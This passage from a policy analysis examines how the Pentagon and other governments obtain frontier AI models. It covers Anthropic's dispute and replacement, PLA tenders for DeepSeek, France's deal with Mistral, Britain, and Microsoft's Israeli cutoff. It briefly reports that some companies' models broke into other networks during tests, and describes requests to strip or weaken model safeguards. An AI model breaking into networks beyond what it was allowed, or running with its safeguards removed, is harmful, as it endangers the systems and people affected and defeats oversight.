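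Palantir's accounts suggest how large that share could be. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the market research firm TBR, puts Palantir's revenue from government contracts in 2025 at $2.4 billion, almost 54 per cent of its total. If Palantir had passed a tenth of this to Anthropic, which is probably a generous assumption, Anthropic would have received $240 million in a year. That is more than the ceiling of Anthropic's own agreement, but only 0.35 per cent of its annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

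Developers may also pay contractors. TBR describes Palantir's FedStart program, which handles security approvals and paperwork for companies that want to sell to the government and charges them based on use. Anthropic joined it in 2025. Selling through a contractor gets a developer into government sooner, but the developer gives up part of the proceeds.

OpenAI has a similar channel in Microsoft's Azure cloud. TBR notes that Palantir works with Microsoft to run OpenAI's models in classified environments. The $200 million ceiling does not include these sales.

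A government contract can also bring in other customers. Breaking Defense reported that OpenAI and xAI both used their Pentagon awards to announce new business units for government. On the day of its award, xAI also made its products available to every federal agency, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. A bank or hospital might trust a model more if the military has approved it for classified work, though there is no good estimate of how much this trust adds to sales.

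The largest omission may be future spending. Fortune put total federal spending on technology at about $140 billion a year, of which AI was a fraction. A developer that eventually won 1 per cent of the total would earn $1.4 billion a year, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. That would justify a sales team without making the company dependent on the federal government. A developer that expects the government to provide a much larger share of its revenue could still think it worth accepting the Pentagon's terms now.

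### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's purchases would give Anthropic some leverage of its own if the military could not do without Claude. In February, two weeks before the ban, a senior official seemed to think replacing it would be awkward, telling Axios that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, but that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

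The replacement started slowly. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, expected it to take more than a month before the military could begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices passed on 1 September. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and Emil Michael told reporters that this would be done by the end of the month.

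The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a Korean summary of the story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had missed its original end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems.

The change took about seven months, roughly five weeks more than planned. That is fast for software inside an intelligence and targeting platform during a war, but long enough to show that Michael had reason to worry about depending on one supplier. If the military had suddenly lost Claude in March, it would have had no ready substitute. Anthropic could not exploit this dependence, because it had offered to help with a changeover and Trump had threatened it with criminal consequences if it did not help.

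Michael told reporters that the results had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". His remarks are weak evidence about which developer makes the best model, because he had negotiated against Anthropic and was defending the outcome, and he may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude. But they suggest that the substitutes were good enough.

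Some staff were less satisfied with the government's own version of these tools. The official who worked much faster with Claude at home was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, which offered no programming interface for connecting a model to other software, a problem that a better model would not fix. The official also told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

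Anthropic's Mythos model was harder to give up. The Pentagon reportedly used it despite the ban, and according to SiliconANGLE, a number of other federal agencies had adopted a preview version by May. Anthropic had not released that version to the public because it was so good at finding undiscovered software flaws. The Pentagon could get a competent general assistant from several companies, but not this ability. It is unclear whether the October cut-off also applied to Mythos.

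### Leverage beyond the contract

Anthropic showed that a developer that relies mainly on commercial customers can afford to lose a Pentagon contract, but many of its business partners could not afford to lose theirs. After Hegseth's post, defense technology companies began to drop Claude, McNamee reported for Capital Brief. They did so before a court had ruled on Anthropic's public argument that Hegseth had no authority to make them. A company like Palantir, which gets more than half its revenue from government, would be reckless to keep a supplier that the defense secretary had called a security risk.

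How a model reaches the military therefore affects who can put pressure on whom. Lawfare points out that a developer with a direct contract has different leverage from one whose model is part of a contractor's platform. In Maven, Anthropic had no customer relationship with the Pentagon to protect, while Palantir had a much larger business at stake.

Anthropic forecast that it would lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The forecast is untested, but it suggests that this indirect pressure mattered far more financially than the prototype agreement, which would have paid at most $100 million a year. Early sales showed no obvious damage. The Financial Times, which Poulson quotes, reported that Anthropic's annual revenue projection had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March.

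Even so, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its prospectus that official actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But this risk had already materialised in June, when the export order on Fable led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial product from all its customers, something no Pentagon purchasing decision could have done.

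Anthropic also could not easily withstand a long interruption in sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, so it has to pay for most of that computing from future revenue or new investment. The government could threaten both by frightening customers, restricting exports or delaying the data centres Anthropic relies on, even if it bought nothing from the company.

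Contract revenue probably gives the government more leverage over some of Anthropic's rivals than over Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the government, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which builds rockets and satellites for the government. A company in this position that refused the Pentagon's terms for an AI model would have to consider its other government business as well as the $200 million.

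## How other governments obtain frontier models

The US government can pressure frontier developers because nearly all the leading ones outside China are American. Other governments can buy from these American companies, support a domestic developer, or download an open-weight model and run it without asking permission. China, France, Britain and Israel combine these routes differently, and much less public information is available about each of them than about the United States.

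### What China's military asks for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases on a public website, and outsiders have learned most of what they know about its use of AI from these notices. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of notices over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. These are a tiny share of what the PLA buys, since the website carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, but could not verify every tender that Cheung and Lau had used (Taipei Times, 2025).

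The most detailed examples come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related notices from the past three years. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices were requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of uncrewed vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range where the model would help with "intelligent attack".

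The PLA was interested in AI for such work before DeepSeek became well known. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for technology related to command, intelligence and targeting.

In November 2026 two House committees added more recent notices in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 request for models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, to run on a military office network. In May 2026 the PLA sought comments on a project that required four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to work on an internal network with no internet access. Anthropic needed Amazon and Palantir to put Claude on similar networks, but a PLA contractor can download the Chinese models' weights and install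 them without the developer's help.

A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or used. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. They and the committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have a reason to emphasise the most alarming notices.

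PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. According to Cheung and Lau, some at the National University of Defense Technology praise the models for running on less advanced Chinese chips. Others complain that R1 is too big for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the critics either were using cut-down versions or had misunderstood the models. Chinese police forces are also trying DeepSeek on surveillance video, but so far they mostly use it to draft documents.

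The tender studies contain little information about money. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), but these are for hardware. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 764 AI-related contracts won by "nontraditional vendors", newer firms from outside the defence industry. They won more contracts than either of the other two groups of suppliers, although CSET concluded that state-owned companies still lead the market.

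### What a Chinese developer can refuse

These contracts pay the companies that install the models, and the developer may earn nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support but has never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. A PLA contractor can do the same, in which case the developer has no contract to cancel and may not know that the PLA is using its model.

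A Chinese developer could still refuse to give the PLA engineering help or early access to new models. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Chinese courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, so a company that wanted to resist would have no equivalent of Judge Lin to appeal to. The tender studies don't describe any developer turning the PLA down, but a refusal would not appear in a purchase notice.

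The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees were moderately confident that the unit and Zhipu were in regular contact, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The reported visits are weak evidence that Zhipu cooperated with the unit, and they don't indicate that it was compelled to.

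American developers' restrictions have not kept their work out of Chinese military research. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found military researchers had trained domestic systems on the two companies' outputs. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, judges it very likely in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA also uses Meta's models for intelligence work. Meta publishes weights under terms that rule out most military use, but it has no practical way to enforce those terms inside a Chinese laboratory.

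Chips are harder to obtain without permission than downloadable models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow to be exported to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Another unit wanted time on a supercomputer with older Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell how much the PLA relies on American hardware, and many of the notices they read require Chinese technology. Still, a military that downloads a model needs chips to run it, so chip suppliers and export officials have some of the influence that the developer gave up by releasing the model.

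### France's agreement with Mistral

France has its own developer, Mistral, a Paris company whose models trail the best American ones. In March 2025 AMIAD, the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, signed a protocol with Mistral that the ministry described as a step towards closer strategic ties. At the same event, the minister announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique.

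A purchasing agreement with Mistral followed within the year. France's armed forces ministry awarded the company a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, with AMIAD in charge, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement lets the armed forces use Mistral's models, software and services. Public bodies attached to the ministry, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use them too, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

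Reports of France's framework agreement with Mistral include no price. A framework usually sets the terms for later orders, so even a published maximum, like the Pentagon's contract ceilings, would not show how much the buyer will spend. It is also unclear whether Mistral attached any limits on use, so the agreement offers little evidence of how a European state would react to a developer's restrictions.

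Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes their joint work on robotics and embedded systems as "ensuring France's technological independence". That is a supplier's sales pitch, and Mistral still trains its models on American chips. But Washington cannot cut the French army off from Mistral's models by ordering a company in California to do it. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep running those even if the two ended their partnership.

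### Britain's reliance on American developers

Britain has relied more on cooperation with American companies. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Neither memorandum is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for secure cloud computing. It is unclear from the public figure how much of the money, if any, will be spent on frontier models.

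Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before their release. In 2024, it tested a new version of Claude with its American counterpart. Developers began giving this access voluntarily. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026, European institutions demanded access, but only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first.

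Testing Mythos lets the institute learn what the model can do and warn ministers about it, but it doesn't give the armed forces a working copy, and the United States can still interrupt the supply. When an American order barred foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable in June, Downing Street reportedly lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, citing the Telegraph, quoted a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* reported talk of a "trusted partner" scheme that Washington had not committed to. The order ended for every country on 30 June, so Britain's early access to evaluations apparently earned it no exemption.

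Britain's spending to become less dependent has gone mostly to supply. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) counts £2 billion of investments and examines whether they amount to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It argues that public services choose established technology companies by default, while British AI firms lack a large early customer to give them steady revenue. The French defence ministry is now roughly that kind of customer for Mistral.

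### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

Israel's military has bought commercial cloud and AI services from American companies, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its access. On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its vice chair, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specific services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company did this because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit.

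Smith justified the decision by writing that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Anthropic's defenders later made much the same argument for its red lines. But Anthropic was arguing over the terms of a new agreement, while Microsoft withdrew a service that a military unit was already using.

Microsoft's privacy commitments also kept it from reading the ministry's data, so the reviewers relied on the company's own records, such as financial statements and staff emails. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper and admitted that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Without journalists and their sources, Microsoft's terms might have had no effect. An Associated Press investigation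 had reported on the military's use of Microsoft's products as early as February, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*.

Even then the effect was limited. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the Guardian's follow-up story, reports that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks later. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If the sources were right, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

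Microsoft kept its other Israeli defence business, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for the country would continue. In October, Human Rights Watch published a letter (*Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025) in which rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies. The digital rights group EFF put similar questions to Google and Amazon, but neither gave a substantive answer.

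Google and Amazon may have less freedom to withhold service than Microsoft had. They supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a 2021 cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that the contract prevented the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. A state that cannot order a foreign supplier to continue service can try to require this by contract, though it might have to enforce the contract in court after the service has stopped.

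Microsoft's withdrawal is the best real example of what Emil Michael feared, a supplier switching off a military customer because it disapproves of a use. Microsoft could cut off the service because it ran in Microsoft's own data centres. Anthropic had no such control over the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Yet the Pentagon treated Anthropic as the security risk and signed a classified-network agreement with Microsoft eight months after the withdrawal.

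### Who needs permission

American officials could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act because the company was under their jurisdiction. Only some of the other four governments have jurisdiction over a comparable company.

| State | Power to compel its main suppliers | Domestic supplier | Open weights as a substitute for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong, with little a company can do in court | Several, close to the frontier | Yes for the model, less so for the chips |
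| France | Emergency requisition under French law | Mistral, behind the American leaders | Yes, for the models Mistral publishes |
| Britain | Weak, since they are American | None independent at the frontier | Possible, but not its main route |
| Israel | Weak over foreign companies, apart from contract terms | None at the frontier | Yes for models, but not for cloud storage |

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the American dispute could not take the same form in Europe. That may be true of the supply-chain designation, but France's defence code lets the cabinet requisition companies and services when the nation faces a serious threat. The French government could use that power on Mistral. It would be of little use against a developer in San Francisco, and no European government has publicly tried to use such a power on an AI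 company.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, so it is not a domestic supplier for Britain.

Open-weight models matter most to a state that can neither compel a developer nor rely on one. They are also catching up in at least one ability that an American developer tried to withhold. The House Homeland Security Committee said that five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. The committee added that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Any army with suitable computers can now have much of the ability that Anthropic reserved for approved customers.

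Unit 8200 needed storage for an enormous archive of calls, which a downloaded model would not have provided. A downloaded model also does not improve by itself. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, while a state that relies on open weights depends on developers continuing to publish them. The House committees report that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Both measures could leave users with ageing models, although neither would disable existing copies.

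Open-weight models also pose a problem for America's allies because the strongest ones are Chinese. CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) says that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. A British or French ministry could run one on its own computers without sending data to China. It would still have to make sure the model had no hidden flaws, and auditing a model's origins and behaviour is difficult.

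### What allies concluded about American models

Allied politicians reacted more strongly to the June access order than to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since the order affected them directly. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call", according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). Kerry writes that he had already heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic's early testing program for Mythos was open only to Americans at first.

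In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report on 7 July that cited the American restrictions. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quotes the committee's warning that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. The government had argued that Britain could be sovereign without owning every layer of the technology, as long as it had enough leverage over those who did. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, doubted that leverage would be enough. She said in Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain needed a realistic plan or risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners".

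The Pentagon dispute also raised concerns about how Washington treats companies. A columnist in the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* thought the legality of the supply-chain designation mattered little to Britain, but called the administration's strategy "a major cause for alarm" because Britain wants to attract the same technology companies.

European defence analysts are also concerned about the rules built into the American systems their governments buy. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, says Europeans had assumed that American AI-enabled weapons would follow principles agreed among the allies. It argues that the Pentagon's AI strategy and Trump's June memorandum have moved away from those principles. On this view, an ally could have uninterrupted access to American systems and still object to the principles they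 follow. The paper concludes that European forces must be able to use advanced models without the United States, and that Europe needs to build an entire AI industry of its own.

These statements are better evidence of alarm than of change. The EU had launched its technological sovereignty initiative in early June, before the access order, and Kerry's count of 135 state-funded AI projects in 46 countries must include many already under way. He also compares the episode to Snowden's disclosures in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. European leaders then called for their own data centres and even a "European internet", and they remained distrustful but still dependent on American technology. TechRepublic noted that recent deals and public spending in Britain and Europe still relied heavily on American companies, even as politicians there talked about sovereignty.

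## Whether state customers have changed developers' rules and lobbying

American developers now do military work that they used to turn away. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened rules on what armed forces or intelligence agencies could do with their technology. The same agencies were becoming customers in those years, and their demand may have led to the changes. But the developers were also competing with each other and with China, and some of their leaders sincerely wanted to help the military. Still, Anthropic refused the largest change that the Pentagon asked for.

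### Google's promise after Project Maven

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes (Fortune, 2024). Google later joined Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles.

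The applications that Google said in those principles it would not pursue included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose products, such as a chatbot that can help to plan an airstrike but is mostly used for other things.

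Google removed the list in February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, does not mention weapons or surveillance. It gives two main reasons for new principles: AI had become a general-purpose technology, and there was a global competition for leadership in which "democracies should lead". Google now promises to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Outsiders would find it much harder to show that Google had weighed benefits and risks badly than to show that it had broken the old promise by building a weapon.

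In April 2026, Google agreed to supply Gemini for classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also committed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, as The Decoder reported, while OpenAI says it kept control of its own filters.

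Google has still turned down some weapons work. According to The Next Web, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February after an internal ethics review. It seems willing to sell general access to a model but not to build a particular weapon, a distinction close to the old "principal purpose" test. That distinction matters less on a classified network, where Google may be unable to tell how the military uses Gemini.

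### What the other developers changed

OpenAI made its main change on 10 January 2024. Its usage policy had banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new policy dropped the words "military and warfare" and prohibited users from harming others, with developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed two days later. OpenAI's public changelog still describes that day's revision only as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

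Anthropic kept its general policy but added exceptions. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, though its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations still applied. By the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, its terms for national security users also allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore been relaxing its rules for military customers for more than a year before it refused to relax them further.

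Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, bans military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model without permission, so Meta had reason to respond to bad publicity as well as to please new customers.

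xAI had the least to give up. In February 2026 a senior official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and another source identified it as xAI. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, xAI was also the only frontier developer to bid fully in the drone contest. OpenAI's part was limited to handling spoken commands.

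| Date | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Worked on Project Maven | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | No use to "develop or use weapons" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | The same policy for governments as for other customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, at first for foreign intelligence analysis |
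| November 2024 | Meta | No military use of Llama | An exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | The 2018 list of excluded applications | A case-by-case assessment of benefits and risks |
| By February 2026 | xAI | Unclassified work | "All lawful use" at any classification level |

Reports conflict on which developers also changed their models. Axios reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work. But Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that only Google and xAI had removed some of their models' restrictions, while OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails. Albergotti's account is more detailed. If it is right, OpenAI accepted a contract with no limits beyond the law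 but supplied a model that would still refuse some lawful requests.

### OpenAI's newer rules

OpenAI has since written much more about military use. Its July 2026 principles for national security work rule out mass domestic surveillance and use-of-force decisions made "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". They do not rule out offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI promises to examine them more closely.

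The principles are looser in places than the red lines that OpenAI announced in February. One red line ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the July document, OpenAI objects to systems that find and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". It says that people need not approve every action and can instead decide in advance what type of target the system may attack, where and for how long. This is very close to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The ban on surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so it might allow a program that government lawyers had authorised with some limits.

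OpenAI put these principles into its general rules in the autumn. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, "including conventional weapons", and they need OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or police work. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, so an approved army can negotiate its own rules. For ordinary customers, the written rule on national security work is now stricter than it was in January 2024.

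OpenAI calls its decisions on particular cases a kind of "case law" that will make the principles clearer over time. Courts usually publish their judgments, but OpenAI promises to share what it learns from its cases "with the company", as far as legal and security duties allow, so the public may never see how it interpreted its own rules.

### Advice and risk forecasts

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained show a less visible way for customers and developers to influence each other. All four 2025 agreements, including Anthropic's, have a section on sharing information. The companies agreed to give the Pentagon "feedback on DoD strategies for frontier AI adoption", which Google's agreement describes as helping to "inform" the department's strategy. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions, on threats and on its plans for adopting AI.

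Under this arrangement, a company that learns early what the Pentagon plans to buy can build it, and one that comments on the plan can recommend something it already sells. The papers don't include any of the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done either.

The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" should help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

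Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that she would rather rely on independent assessments. She said that letting developers settle questions of risk on which lives depend is a "subversion of democratic processes." In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that make the companies look good, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She also doubted that companies whose models had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests were fit to design safeguards.

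Khlaaf's point about the conflict of interest is a good one. A seller has reasons to play down a fault that might lose the sale, and to play up a threat that its product could counter. But the developers know things about unreleased models that no independent assessor can know without their help, so the Pentagon should ask them and also pay somebody else to check. The break-ins that Khlaaf mentions are a reason to doubt the companies' competence, but they are also evidence that some of the companies' warnings about losing control of AI were justified.

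So far the Pentagon has not deferred to AI developers' advice about risks when it was inconvenient. Anthropic had agreed as a contractor to provide risk forecasts. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, gave one when he warned that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon treated it as an attempt to seize a veto.

The advice could still affect more than purchasing. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Michael therefore helps to assess AI's risks for the government while also buying models from developers who send his department their forecasts.

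### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon wanted to change OpenAI's models as well as its rules. The document, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same label.

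The parties have since disputed what this document is. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.
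3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.
4. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later with its agreement for classified networks. The later agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its full text.

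OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon could prove it by releasing the correct document. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had released it when The Intercept published its story in September. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it disclosed the lawsuit and printed the denials in full. Evans's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, though readers cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted it without seeing the final text.

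It is also uncertain what the clause would have meant in practice. Khlaaf thinks it probably referred to "little or no safeguards". It might have meant something milder, like the greater willingness to handle classified material that Anthropic advertises for Claude Gov. But the clause as released does not list any requests that the model should still refuse. Google's reported promise to adjust its filters on request could have a similar effect, and Google has not described that promise as a draft.

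Khlaaf also objects to companies setting the guardrails at all, because she thinks states should decide how to wage war. She is therefore closer to the Pentagon than to Anthropic on who should decide, although she distrusts what both are doing.

### Employees who objected

Google's staff made the company give up a military contract in 2018, but failed to stop it from signing a classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Nearly 600 employees, many of them from Google DeepMind, had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work by the time news of the agreement came out, and about a thousand had signed by early May. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees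 to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud" to be part of a consortium of companies supporting national security.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons for the difference. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace, and companies hope that AI will replace more of them. Google also shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise in 2018. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because the company had never clearly told them.

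The letter's signatories also had a weaker argument than the Maven protesters had in 2018. The protesters could ask Google to stay out of a business that most of its competitors for AI talent were avoiding. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's punishment had shown what might happen to a company that refused.

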